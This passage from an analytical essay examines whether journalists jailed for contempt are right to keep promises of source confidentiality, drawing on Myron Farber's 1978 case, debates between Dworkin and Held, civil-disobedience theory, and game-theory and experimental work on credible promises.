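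The deal also spared Wolf a harder decision, because both of his answers were "no" and incriminated nobody. If he had recognized the person the officer was chasing, an honest answer would have made him a witness against that person, which he had gone to jail to avoid.

### The argument for refusing

The moral case for refusal is stronger when a reporter has given a source her word. It goes roughly like this:

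1. The reporter promised to keep the source's identity secret.
2. A promise binds even when keeping it is costly.
3. A court order does not cancel the promise.
4. So the reporter should refuse to answer and accept the penalty.

#### What the promise meant

Even if the reporter made a promise, it may not have covered court orders. Adults know that courts can make people testify, so perhaps "I won't reveal your name" means "I won't reveal it unless the law makes me," just as a promise to meet for lunch doesn't apply if one of the people is in the hospital.

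Two philosophers argued about this in letters about Farber's case in The New York Review of Books in December 1978. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who had written an article against Farber's position, thought reporters could manage with a promise to keep information secret unless a judge ruled that it was important to someone's defense. Virginia Held, who had been a reporter, replied that a nervous source needs the reporter to take on any later pressure to talk. She thought it would be devastating if reporters could promise silence only "as long as no court asks me about it." Dworkin called this hyperbolic and wrote that the press had exposed plenty of crime and corruption without ever having the protection Held wanted.

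Dworkin may be right about the effect on journalism, but Held has the better account of what an unqualified promise means. A hospital emergency is a remote possibility that neither diner was thinking about, whereas a subpoena is one of the main things a source worries about, especially if she is leaking government records. It would be strange to read the reporter's promise as lapsing in a situation it was meant to cover.

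This reply only works if the reporter made an unqualified promise. She can tell a source that she will go to jail for him, or that she will fight a subpoena but obey a final order, and he can then decide whether to talk. Many of these conversations are probably vaguer, and the reporter and source may remember them differently, as Taricani and Bevilacqua did.

#### Evidence owed to someone else

Most people would agree that a promise can bind the person who made it even when keeping it harms him. But keeping a reporter's promise may harm somebody else. If a defendant is entitled to evidence that might clear him, a reporter can't take away that right by promising a source confidentiality, just as a man can't give away the use of his neighbor's car by promising it to a friend. The defendant never agreed to the reporter's promise and probably didn't know about it.

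Dworkin made a version of this objection. He distinguished arguments of policy, that a rule benefits the community overall, from arguments of principle, that a person is entitled to something even if the community would be better off denying it. He thought the defendant's right to evidence was a matter of principle, because convicting an innocent man is wrong even when it is useful. The reporter's privilege, he argued, was a matter of policy. Its defenders said that the public would get more news if reporters could protect sources, and Nieman Reports summarized the press's case in much the same way at the time. Dworkin thought it made no sense to balance the two, because a right has to prevail over a marginal gain to the public, and only something like a serious emergency could justify overriding it.

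Frederick Schauer, a law professor, agreed that Farber should lose but thought the case was less simple. He argued that every trial carries some risk of convicting an innocent person, and that if avoiding this risk always came before the general welfare, society could never try anyone. He concluded that the right to a fair trial already involves some balancing. Dworkin answered that abolishing trials would be a catastrophe, and that a right can give way to prevent a catastrophe without giving way to every modest public benefit.

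Held's objection seems more damaging to Dworkin. She argued that reporters' obligations to keep their promises are themselves matters of principle. Most people surely think of promises this way, since a person who breaks her word to a friend has wronged the friend, whether or not trust in society declines. If Held is right, the reporter has a duty to the source and another to the defendant, and it is no longer enough to say that rights beat policy.

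But this doesn't fully justify her refusing the court order. People can't usually escape an existing duty to one person by making a promise to another, and Held herself left open whether the reporter should sometimes yield to a defendant. The best reply on the reporter's behalf is that the law has never required people to give all the evidence they have. Lawyers and priests may keep some secrets even when this hurts a defendant, so the question is whether reporters should be allowed to as well. Dworkin thought they shouldn't. In his view, lawyers and priests may stay silent because other people have rights to legal representation and religious practice, and sources have no comparable right to accuse someone anonymously.

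The objection is strongest when the evidence might keep an innocent person out of prison. It is weaker when a prosecutor wants help with an investigation, particularly if he hasn't looked elsewhere. Chen's case falls somewhere in between. She says that officials wronged her, but she is seeking compensation and nobody is trying to imprison her.

#### Who decides

Only the source can release the reporter from her promise, so in that sense a court order does not cancel it. But promises can conflict with other people's claims, and settling such conflicts is a large part of what courts are for. If a reporter may overrule a judge on grounds of conscience, it is hard to see why a banker or a police officer may not. A concurring justice in Farber's case thought it absurd that "the press, and not the courts, should be the final arbiter."

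The reporter also has an obvious bias, because her own reputation and future access to sources are at stake in the conflict she is judging. She is usually the only person who has seen the evidence.

The reporter's best answer to the charge that she is claiming the final say is that she disobeys one order openly, doesn't pretend it is void, and lets the court punish her.

### Openly accepted punishment

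Martin Luther King Jr. gave the best-known statement of this idea in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963). He wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty." He thought a person who accepts the penalty to awaken the community's conscience shows the highest respect for law.

John Rawls included a similar condition in his account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. By accepting the legal consequences, the protester shows she is still loyal to the legal system as a whole. Rawls also discussed conscientious refusal, which is disobeying a more or less direct legal order for reasons of conscience that need not be political. That seems closer to what most jailed reporters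 do. The judge has given the reporter a direct order, everyone knows she has disobeyed it, and her main purpose is to keep her word. Wolf did a bit of both, since he also campaigned for a federal shield law.

Accepting the penalty partly answers the worry about private judgment, because the reporter can't exempt herself without being punished. Turning up at the jail also leaves the court's authority largely intact, unlike lying under oath, burning her notes or fleeing the country.

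A reporter's willingness to go to jail does not show that she is right, since people have gone willingly to jail for terrible causes. Rawls thought that civil disobedience was normally justified only against a clear and substantial injustice, after ordinary political appeals had failed. King was resisting segregation, which was entirely unjust. The duty to give evidence is not entirely unjust, and reporters who were themselves on trial would presumably want other people to obey it. A reporter therefore has the much harder task of showing that the duty is unjust as applied to her.

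The historian Howard Zinn argued in *Disobedience and Democracy* (1968) that if it is right to break a law, punishing someone for breaking it is wrong, and there is no duty to submit to the punishment. His argument is reasonable when applied to segregation, but it suits reporters less well because they mostly accept that courts may demand evidence and are asking for an exception.

Civil contempt also fits the theory awkwardly. A fixed sentence can look like something a witness serves in exchange for the right to stay silent, but a judge who jails her until she talks is still demanding the answer. And her time in jail, however long, doesn't help a defendant who needs the evidence.

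### Myron Farber

Farber's case is the hardest test of the argument, because the person asking for his notes was on trial for murder.

In June 1975 the *New York Times* received a letter claiming that a surgeon had murdered 40 patients. Farber traced the story to Riverdell Hospital in Oradell, New Jersey, where 13 patients had died suspiciously before or after routine surgery in 1966, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *State v. Jascalevich*. That year hospital officials had opened the locker of the chief surgeon, Mario Jascalevich, and found 18 mostly empty vials of curare, a muscle relaxant that can stop a person's breathing. Jascalevich said he used the drug in experiments on dogs, and the county prosecutor dropped the matter.

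Farber's first article appeared in January 1976 and called the surgeon "Dr. X." He had shown the new county prosecutor a deposition that was missing from the official file, and the prosecutor reopened the investigation. In May a grand jury indicted Jascalevich for five murders. The judge later dismissed two of the charges.

The trial began in 1978. Jascalevich's lawyer, Raymond Brown, argued that other doctors had framed his client and that Farber had worked with prosecutors to advance their careers. Farber testified in May, and Brown then subpoenaed all of his notes and other material on the case, covering 193 potential witnesses.

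#### The demand for private inspection

On June 30 the trial judge, William Arnold, ordered Farber and the *Times* to give him the material so that he could read it privately (*in camera*) and decide what the defense should have. Farber's lawyers wanted a hearing first, at which Brown would have to show that the notes were relevant and that he couldn't get the information elsewhere. Arnold said he would hold a full hearing once he had the notes.

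Brown could hardly explain what was in notes he had never seen. But if a judge read them, one more person would learn the name of a source who had been promised secrecy. Justice Thurgood Marshall declined to block the order, but he thought that many criminal informants would refuse to talk to a reporter if a judge might later read the notes.

Farber refused. On July 24 another judge, Theodore Trautwein, held him and the *Times* in civil and criminal contempt. For civil contempt, Farber was to stay in jail until he obeyed, and the *Times* was to pay $5,000 a day. For criminal contempt, Trautwein fined the *Times* $100,000 and sentenced Farber to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *New York Times Co. v. Jascalevich*, White (1978), Justice White, who wrote the *Branzburg* opinion, denied a request to suspend the civil penalties. Farber went to jail on August 4, according to NZPA-Reuter's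 *Scathing attack on 'N.Y. Times'*.

The *Times* gave its own documents to the court on August 18 and asked to be released from contempt. According to *The Farber Case Revisited* (Goodale, 1979), these were about 45 pages, mostly a letter from the paper's original source, and the court already had copies from other people. The judge accused the paper of having "sanitized" its files and continued the fines.

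#### The New Jersey Supreme Court

The New Jersey Supreme Court (1978) upheld the contempt judgments on September 21 by five votes to two. Justice Mountain, writing for the majority, thought that *Branzburg* had settled the First Amendment claim. He agreed that the wording of New Jersey's shield law, one of the strongest in the country, fully covered Farber. But the state constitution gives every defendant the right to compel witnesses to appear and produce documents, and a statute can't override the constitution.

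The majority did not leave reporters with nothing. In future cases, before a judge could inspect a reporter's material, the defendant would have to show that

- the material was probably relevant to the defense;
- he could not get it from a less intrusive source; and
- he had a legitimate need to see and use it.

Farber had been asking for more or less this hearing, and the majority agreed that reporters were entitled to one. But it decided that Farber didn't need one because the trial record already met the test, and Mountain listed several examples. Farber had tracked down Lee Henderson, an attendant at a laboratory where Jascalevich had reportedly experimented on dogs, and had taken a written statement from him. Henderson at first refused to give investigators a statement because he was afraid of contradicting what he had told Farber. A toxicologist who had given Farber notes, some of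 which were now missing, had died before the defense could interview him. An operating room attendant who had opened Jascalevich's locker had talked to Farber but would not talk to the defense.

The dissenters also thought that reporters were subject to the courts. Justice Pashman, in *State v. Jascalevich*, objected that Farber had gone to jail before anyone had heard his defense, and that the majority had taken its facts almost word for word from Jascalevich's brief. He read the shield law as absolute except where a defendant's constitutional rights required otherwise. Because "No one is above the law," Pashman wrote, Farber would have had to comply if Jascalevich had proved his need at a proper hearing.

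Justice Alan Handler agreed with much of the majority's reasoning but thought a private inspection "partially destroys the privilege" and so needs a strong justification. Arnold had given almost no justification, and Handler did not think an appeals court could supply one by picking examples from a small part of a huge record.

The dissenters seem right about the procedure. A hearing might have taken a day or two in a trial that had already lasted months, and the state's own attorney general had asked for one. Pashman also usefully suggested letting Farber delete informants' names and other identifying details before the judge read anything. That would have given sources most of the protection they need from a promise, while letting the judge look for evidence that might clear Jascalevich.

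#### The book contract

In August, while Farber was in jail, his lawyers asked a federal judge, Frederick Lacey, to free him because he had never had a hearing. The request went badly, because Lacey learned that Farber had a $75,000 contract with Doubleday for a book about the case, half of it payable on signing, and that nobody had told the other judges.

In *Farber v. Job*, Lacey (1978) accused Farber of "standing on an altar of greed." He argued that Farber's book would be worth much more if the jury convicted Jascalevich, so Farber had a financial reason to withhold anything that might help the defense. Lacey also thought it ludicrous that Farber could share material with a publisher but not with a judge. When Lacey demanded to know where the manuscript was, Farber withdrew his petition.

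A few days later Farber gave the manuscript to the trial court. Goodale writes that it revealed no confidences and that the defense, after stressing the book's importance, never asked to see it. Goodale was not neutral, since he had been an executive of the *Times*'s parent company, but the defense's lack of interest suggests that the manuscript was less important than Lacey supposed.

The contract has little bearing on whether Farber owed his sources silence. If he made a promise, the prospect of making money did not cancel it, and newspapers make money from confidential sources too. The contract matters more to the objection about private judgment. Only Farber knew what was in his files, and he was asking a man on trial for murder to trust that he wasn't hiding anything that would help the defense. That was a lot to ask when Farber stood to gain financially from a conviction.

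According to *Farber's Case*, a Harvard Crimson student editorial written while the case was still going on, Farber admitted in court that he had let one of his publisher's editors see his notes. If the notes contained confidential names, he had already broken the promise he was in jail for keeping. If they didn't, it is harder to see why a judge could not have read them too.

#### How well the argument fits Farber

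Lacey also wrote that Farber had not promised his sources confidentiality. That would defeat the argument if true, but it is doubtful. The witness Lacey discussed was Farber's literary agent, who was unlikely to know what Farber had told each source, and the protection of confidential sources was central to Farber's defense. Years later Farber explained his refusal slightly differently, telling the *Times* that a reporter has to follow her conscience and "the traditions of the profession" (Liptak 2005, *Go Directly to Jail*).

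A bigger problem is that Farber withheld more than any promise of anonymity could cover. The defense already knew who Henderson and the operating room attendant were, so he had no names to protect, though he may have promised some of these people that he would keep what they said private. Jascalevich's claim to Henderson's written statement looks much stronger than Farber's, because the statement was an earlier account by a potential witness on an important part of the defense, and apparently only Farber could provide it.

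Farber had a much better case for withholding the names of people the defense did not know about. He could also fairly complain that the subpoena was too broad and that he had not been given a hearing. So his most defensible course was probably to offer the statements of known witnesses, black out the rest, and go to jail over the names if Arnold insisted on them. Lacey was sure that Farber would have refused even after a full hearing. Goodale maintained that, apart from the shield law, a hearing was all he had wanted. Farber never got one, so nobody can be certain whether he would have complied afterward.

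Dworkin believed that Farber had no right to withhold the notes, but he condemned the jailing and wrote that Farber deserved gratitude for making a personal sacrifice to test a principle.

#### Acquittal, fines and pardon

Farber got out of jail temporarily during his appeal, then went back. Toward the end of the trial he testified almost every day and returned to jail every night. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Faculty Discusses Future Of Farber Case* (1978) reports that he was freed after 40 days, when the case went to the jury on October 24, 1978, because his notes could no longer affect the trial. The jury acquitted Jascalevich after two hours, and the court suspended Farber's six-month criminal sentence.

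In his closing speech, Brown told the jury that Farber's refusal to hand over his notes proved there was a conspiracy against his client. So the refusal did not send an innocent man to prison, and it may even have helped him. That was partly luck, because when Farber refused in July, he could not have known that the jury would acquit. A conviction would have left open whether something in his files could have prevented it.

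Accounts of the fines differ, mostly because some leave out Farber's own. The *Times* paid $100,000 for criminal contempt and $185,000 for civil contempt, at $5,000 a day for 37 days. Time's *Farcer Finis* reports the combined $285,000 and says the *Times* also spent more than $200,000 on lawyers. Farber's $1,000 criminal fine brings the total fines to $286,000. Mountain's opinion also mentions a $1,000 fine on Farber under the civil judgment, but Goodale's total includes only one of Farber's fines.

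Governor Brendan Byrne of New Jersey pardoned Farber and the *Times* in January 1982. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press has written that he ordered the return of all $286,000, but the *Times* reported at the time that he returned $101,000. The smaller figure is more likely, because it equals the total of the criminal fines and a pardon normally forgives crimes. The paper's lawyer still planned to ask for the other $185,000.

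In 1979, the New Jersey legislature strengthened the state's shield law by setting out a procedure for defendants who want a reporter's material. In *State v. Boiardo* (1980), the state supreme court protected letters in a reporter's possession even from a judge's private inspection.

Governor Edward King of Massachusetts was less forgiving than Byrne. On August 31, 1982, Paul Corsetti of the *Boston Herald-American* began a 90-day sentence for refusing to testify about his interview with a murder suspect. King said he would try to get the sentence shortened, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. governor seeks release of jailed reporter* (1982). But he would not pardon Corsetti, because he did not think the press should have more privileges than anyone else.

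## What makes a costly promise believable

A reporter jailed for contempt because she kept her promise to a source could get out by breaking it. The threat of jail therefore gives her a reason to break her promise, and a source who trusts her has to believe that something else will outweigh that reason.

A promise is credible if the person relying on it has good reason to expect the promiser to keep it, even when doing so brings hardship. A promise can be sincere without being credible. A young reporter may mean it when she tells a source she would go to jail for him, then name him after two nights in a cell. The source would be safer with an older colleague who privately thinks such promises are foolish but keeps hers because naming a source would end her career.

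A promise can be credible without being legally enforceable, as most promises between friends are. The Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991) that a source can sometimes sue for damages if a newspaper breaks its promise and prints his name. But a court is very unlikely to award damages against a reporter who named a source because a court ordered it.

### When a source should talk

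Suppose that talking to a reporter is worth *b* to a source, who may want to expose a crooked boss or settle a score. He loses *L* if his name comes out. There is a chance *q* that a court will order the reporter to name him, and a chance *s* that she will hold out if it does. The chance that his name comes out is then

*p* = *q*(1 − *s*)

and he should talk if *b* is greater than *pL*.

Suppose *b* is 10 and *L* is 200, in any units, so that exposure would hurt the source 20 times as much as talking helps him, and *q* is 0.2. His expected loss is 0.2 × 200 × (1 − *s*), or 40(1 − *s*), which is less than 10 only if *s* is more than 0.75. He should therefore keep quiet unless he thinks the reporter has more than a 75% chance of holding out.

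The general condition is that *s* must be greater than 1 − *b*/(*qL*). With *b* still at 10, the answer changes a lot with the other two numbers:

| Loss if his name comes out (*L*) | Chance of a court order (*q*) | *s* must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

An official who might go to prison for leaking needs to be nearly certain that a reporter will protect his identity, while a source who risks only mild embarrassment, or whose story is unlikely to interest a court, can talk to almost any reporter.

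The model leaves out two important things. First, the source's name may come out in another way, such as through phone records, even if the reporter never reveals it. Second, *b* counts only what the source gains, not what the public gains. He may keep quiet even when the public would gain far more from the story than he would, which is roughly what Justice Stewart feared in *Branzburg*.

### When a reporter should hold out

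The reporter should hold out as long as *K* + *R* is greater than the harm to her of the remaining days in jail, where *K* is the weight she gives her conscience and *R* is the value to her of future sources.

Suppose everything is measured in days, with *K* at 120 and *R* at 60. A *K* of 120 means that she would rather spend up to 120 days in jail than betray a source, even if nobody ever found out. Together, *K* and *R* come to 180. If she expects to spend 168 days in jail, the time Leggett served, she should go to jail, because 168 is less than 180. If she expects 200, she should answer the questions on the first day.

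After serving 157 of the 168 days, she would have much less reason to talk than on the day she arrived. Giving in would save her only 11 days, and she would still lose everything that *K* and *R* stand for. Kopel and Blackman (2002), in *Abuse of Power*, argued that if Leggett hadn't given in by Christmas Eve, after 157 days, she wasn't going to in the last 11, and prosecutors might as well have let her go home to her family. Their article is a fierce attack on the Justice Department, but the reasoning is sound.

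It also implies, oddly, that a reporter who knows from the start how long she will be in jail and how bad it will be should either give in immediately or never. She would change her mind partway through only if something else changed too.

The reporter's health might fail. If illness makes each remaining day 20 times as hard to bear, the last 11 days are as hard to bear as 220 ordinary ones, and she should talk even though she is nearly out. She might also have misjudged what jail would be like. Most reporters have never been jailed, and some of the pressure of civil contempt probably comes from finding out what it is like.

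The end date might change. If a judge had extended the grand jury's term by six months when Leggett had 11 days left in jail, she would have faced about 194 days, which is more than 180. Kopel and Blackman warned that a new grand jury could keep her in jail into 2003, but that threat gave her less reason to talk than an extension would have. She could wait out the 11 days, with a good chance of never having to answer, and decide whether to talk if a second subpoena came.

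Some jailed witnesses have no set release date. If a witness has a 1 in 200 chance of getting out on any given day, she can expect to wait about 200 days when she arrives, and about 200 more even after she has served 157.

The source can't see *K* or *R*, so *s* is his estimate of the chance that they add up to more than the jail time she will face. Suppose he thinks the total is spread evenly among reporters from 0 to 400 days. If a refusal usually means 40 days in jail, he would expect 90% of reporters to hold out. At 100 days the figure is 75%, which is exactly where the source in the first example stops talking, and at 168 days it is 58%. Long jail terms can therefore keep sources from talking even if no reporter ever serves one.

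### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how people make such commitments believable. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether people can make these commitments.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes a binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. That is now his real limit, and he only has to show the seller the bet. He gains by giving up some of his freedom, as long as he can't get it back and the seller knows it.

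A reporter could try something similar by signing a contract to forfeit her house if she ever names a source, but a judge would probably refuse to enforce it. Schelling also noticed that the other side can get around such contracts by arranging for the person owed the forfeit to release the signer.

A reporter might do better to make sure she can't comply with a subpoena. Schelling's examples of this tactic include time locks on bank vaults, which make it pointless for a robber to threaten the staff. A reporter who never learns a source's name can't reveal it, and one who routinely throws away old notes can't hand them over. But she usually needs to know who a source is to judge whether he is telling the truth, and destroying notes after a subpoena arrives is likely to be a crime.

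Textbooks say that a corporation has the right to sue and the "right" to be sued, and Schelling asked who would want the second. He answered that a company nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts, because nobody could rely on its word. He called the right to be sued "the power to accept a commitment." A reporter mostly lacks this power when her source needs it, because the courts that would normally enforce a promise are the ones ordering her to break it.

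When the law can't enforce a promise, people may be unable to make it credible. Schelling described a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to identify him, and both would be better off if the promise were credible, but once the prisoner is free he has every reason to go to the police. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each man could expose the other.

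The prisoner would in effect be giving a hostage, something he will lose if he breaks his word. The economist Oliver Williamson developed this idea in "Credible Commitments" (1983), an article about business contracts. A manufacturer may be afraid to build equipment that is useful for only one customer, because the customer could then cancel the order. If the customer puts up something valuable that it will lose by canceling, the manufacturer can safely build the equipment.

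Williamson also saw that hostages tempt whoever holds them. He wrote that a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the ugly one as a hostage, because the other side will be less inclined to keep her. This temptation seems to be the main problem with hostages in journalism. If a reporter promised to pay a source $50,000 if his name came out, he might reveal it himself to collect the money. She would do better to offer him something that is valuable to her but useless to him.

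### Reputation

A journalist's reputation comes close. If she betrays a source, he can tell other people, and she may find nobody willing to talk to her, but he gains only revenge by ruining her. Schelling thought pledging one's reputation was sometimes the only way to make a commitment.

In the model, *R* is the number of days in jail that a reporter's future confidential sources are worth to her. If they are worth six days for each year she goes on working, *R* is 60 when she has ten years left and 6 in her last year. A source should worry more about a reporter who is about to retire, or about someone writing a single book who may never need another confidential source.

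Reputation also affects prosecutors. Schelling pointed out that a union that bargains with many employers can credibly refuse a concession to one of them, because the others would demand it too. A reporter who names one source has shown every prosecutor and defense lawyer that a subpoena can make her talk. Refusing to name a source may therefore protect her later sources in two ways, by raising *s* and by lowering *q*.

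According to Schelling, reputation can support a commitment only if other people can see both the promise and whether it was kept. Grand jury secrecy makes this harder, as Branzburg's lawyers pointed out. A source whom a reporter names will often find out, because investigators will come to see him. Other sources may not find out, and the betrayed source may be unable to complain publicly. A reporter's refusal to testify is much easier to see, because she goes to jail for it.

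Schelling also suggested that two people who don't yet trust each other start with a few minor agreements, so that each risks little while learning whether the other keeps her word. A source can do this by telling a reporter something trivial in confidence and seeing whether it gets out. But this mostly tests whether she is discreet, and a discreet reporter may still give up a secret when she is jailed.

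### Conscience

Sources would be at risk if reporters cared only about their careers. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can hold people to a commitment when self-interest can't. Someone who would feel awful about cheating won't cheat even when she could get away with it. This makes her a good partner, even though it looks like a handicap, and people who can tell what she is like will want to deal with her.

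Frank asked readers to imagine that, at a crowded concert, they had lost an envelope with their name on it and $1,000 in cash inside. He asked whether they could name anyone outside their family who would certainly return it. Most people can, although they have probably never seen that person find lost cash.

His argument depends on two claims: that people sometimes keep their word even when doing so hurts them and nobody will punish them for breaking it, and that others can identify such people in advance. The experimental evidence for the first claim is good, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

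#### A game with a hidden betrayal

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to play for real money. Player A could stay out, and then each player got $5. If A went in, the outcome depended on player B:

- If B chose "Don't Roll," B got $14 and A got nothing.
- If B chose "Roll," B got $10 and the experimenters rolled a die. A got $12 unless it came up 1, in which case A got nothing.

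If A went in and got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had selfishly chosen not to roll the die or had rolled an unlucky number, like a source who never learns what a reporter told the grand jury. The players met only once, so B had no reputation to protect. If B cares only about money, B never rolls, and A should stay out.

In some sessions B could first send A a written message, which B was free to ignore afterward. Messages raised the share of Bs who rolled from 44% to 67%, and the share of pairs in which A went in and B rolled from 20% to 50%. In a version that paid each player $7 if A stayed out, messages raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49%. Messages from A to B made no real difference.

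Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of promises, since people who already intend to roll are more willing to say so. Comparing sessions with and without messages is fairer.

Charness and Dufwenberg explained the results by guilt at letting someone down. Suppose B thinks that A expects B to roll with probability τ. A then expects about 10τ dollars from going in, and B feels guilty about taking that away. If γ is how sensitive B is to guilt, B rolls when

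14 − 10γτ < 10

which means that γτ must be more than 0.4. A promise raises τ, because B assumes that A believed it. In the $5 sessions with messages, Bs who rolled guessed on average that the As who went in had expected 73% of Bs to roll. Bs who didn't roll guessed 45%.

If this is right, *K* depends on what the reporter thinks her source expects. She should feel less bound by "I'll do my best to protect you" than by "I'll go to jail before I give them your name." Held may have had good reason to worry about promises that lapse on a judge's order.

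Students might also behave well because a researcher is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repeat of the experiment, meant to remove any concern about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so the motive seems internal.

#### The promise itself or the expectation

Another possible explanation, which Vanberg (2008) raised in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, is that people simply like to keep their word, and their guesses about other people's expectations follow from what they already plan to do.

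He separated the two by switching partners. In his experiment in Jena, Germany, 192 students exchanged messages in pairs before a random draw decided which member of each pair would choose whether to roll. The payoffs were the same as before, but in euros. Most students promised to roll if chosen. Then half of the choosers got a new partner and could read the messages that partner had exchanged with someone else. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so those who had received a promise still expected their partner to keep it.

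Choosers rolled 73% of the time for the partner they had promised, but only 54% of the time for a new partner who had a promise from someone else. Their estimates of what the partner expected were nearly the same in both cases, at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, so avoiding disappointing people doesn't seem to be the only motive. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep promises as such. The result suggests that a source may be less safe if his name passes to somebody who never promised him anything.

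A later experiment with 226 students in Rome found the opposite. It added Vanberg's partner switch to the original Santa Barbara game, where only B sends a message. Bs who had promised to roll did so 74% of the time for their own partner and almost as often, 70%, for a new partner who had received someone else's promise. For a new partner who had received no promise, they rolled 59% of the time. Their choices seemed to depend on what the partner expected, not on who had made the promise.

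One possible reason is that Vanberg's students could promise each other the same thing, and so had something like a deal, while in Rome only one side made a promise. A reporter and a source also have a deal, since the source gives information in return for the reporter's silence. Vanberg's result therefore seems more relevant to them, though it would be rash to rely heavily on this comparison.

The moral force of a promise and the hope of future dealings are probably both real motives for keeping it, and Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) treat them as separate. Stone and Stremitzer cite several experiments in which people kept promises more often when the other person had expected them to, or had already relied on the promise. Sources have usually relied heavily on a reporter's promise by the time a subpoena arrives. They may do well to tell the reporter at the start exactly what they would lose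 if identified.

#### Pessimism about other people's promises

In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) offered American online workers a choice between 5 cents unconditionally and 15 cents if they promised to give back 5 cents at the end of a survey. Nobody would punish them for keeping all of it. About 95% of those who promised gave money back, compared with 33% of people who took the 15 cents and were free to return whatever they liked.

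In another round, some people got $2 and promised to return $1. Of those who understood the task, 89% returned it. When the researchers stopped reminding people of the promise and gave some of them a way to hide breaking it, between 61% and 74% still returned the dollar.

Woike and Kanngiesser also paid other people to guess the results. These people were about right on how many would return money without a promise, but they guessed that only 58% of those who typed out a promise would keep it, when 95% did. If sources are as pessimistic about reporters, some will keep quiet even though the reporter is reliable enough for them to talk. For example, a source who needs *s* to be above 0.75 but puts it at 0.6 won't talk, even if the reporter has a 90% chance of holding out.

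#### How far this is from jail

A source shouldn't use these rates in the model, even though some are close to 0.75, because the stakes were so much lower. Keeping a promise cost the students in Santa Barbara $4 and the online workers at most $1, while Leggett spent 168 days in jail for keeping hers.

The British game show *Golden Balls* involved larger stakes. In the final, two contestants could talk before secretly choosing to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) covers 574 finalists, who played for an average of more than $20,000. About half promised to split. Overall, 53% split, and those who had clearly promised to were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so. The share of all contestants who split fell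 as jackpots rose from small to medium, then leveled off at around 45%.

That is some reason to think promises still mean something when a lot of money is involved. But contestants were on national television, so some may have split to look good. The people who promised may also have already been nicer, and van den Assem and colleagues don't claim that promising caused anyone to split.

In *Promises and cooperation* (2010), Belot and colleagues studied a similar Dutch game show and found that players who volunteered a promise were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who didn't. Promises made at the host's request were not associated with more cooperation. The same may be true of reporters' promises, since sources often have to ask for them and few reporters who want the story will say no.

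There are two other big differences. A contestant keeps or breaks a promise once, in a few seconds, whereas a reporter jailed for civil contempt has to keep it again every day. And no judge told any of these people that they were legally obliged to break their word. The closest case was an experiment in which Woike and Kanngiesser instructed anyone who won a guessing game to pay nothing back. A few participants complained that this conflicted with their promise, and they stood to gain only 10 cents. So the experiments make it quite likely that *K* is more than zero for most people, but they don't show whether it is worth 2 days in jail or 200.

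A source also can't easily tell by looking whether a reporter is trustworthy. Frank's second claim was that people can recognize a trustworthy partner. Van den Assem and colleagues describe a study in which people watched clips of the Dutch show and estimated how likely each player was to cooperate. Their estimates were only seven percentage points higher for players who cooperated than for those who didn't. A source who spends weeks getting to know a reporter has more evidence than those viewers had. But winning people's confidence is part of a reporter's job, and some reporters surely seem more trustworthy than they are.

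### Jail as a signal

Going to jail can show a journalist's commitment to protecting a source in a way that a conversation can't. This idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's work on job applicants. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, so they have to rely on what Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, called "imperfect indicators," such as education.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education could be informative about workers' ability even if it taught nothing useful, provided it was harder for the less able. In the paper's simplest example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the less able workers *y* and the more able ones *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to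 gain 1, so he doesn't get the education. A more able worker spends only 0.75 to gain 1, so he does. Employers therefore judge everyone correctly, although the education itself produced nothing. The same thing happens with any requirement between 1 and 2.

Jail can sort reporters in a similar way. Suppose *K* is 120 days for a steadfast reporter and 20 for an opportunist, and that refusing to talk is worth another 60 days to either of them because it will attract future sources. The steadfast reporter will then accept up to 180 days in jail and the opportunist up to 80. If they expect between 80 and 180 days, only the steadfast reporter goes to jail, so sources can tell them apart. Sources learn nothing if the reporters expect less than 80 days, because both go to jail, or more than 180, because both talk.

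The credibility of a reporter's promise depends on how long she expected to be in jail when she refused to name her source, which may be quite different from how long she was there. Farber served only 40 days, but he risked far more when he refused. A fine that a reporter's employer pays shows very little about the reporter, although it may show something about the employer.

Jail time is a weaker signal when it also brings fame. If a book deal is worth 100 days in jail to the opportunist, he will accept up to 180 days as well, so a reporter who has served 168 may or may not be an opportunist. This is a better reason to care about Farber's contract with Doubleday than Judge Lacey's complaint about greed. The contract doesn't prove that Farber was an opportunist, but it makes his time in jail slightly weaker evidence that he wasn't.

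A source may care only whether a reporter would go to jail again, but if circumstances change, that can depend on why she went the first time. Someone who went for the sake of her career has less reason to go again once her career is nearly over, or if she can talk without anyone finding out.

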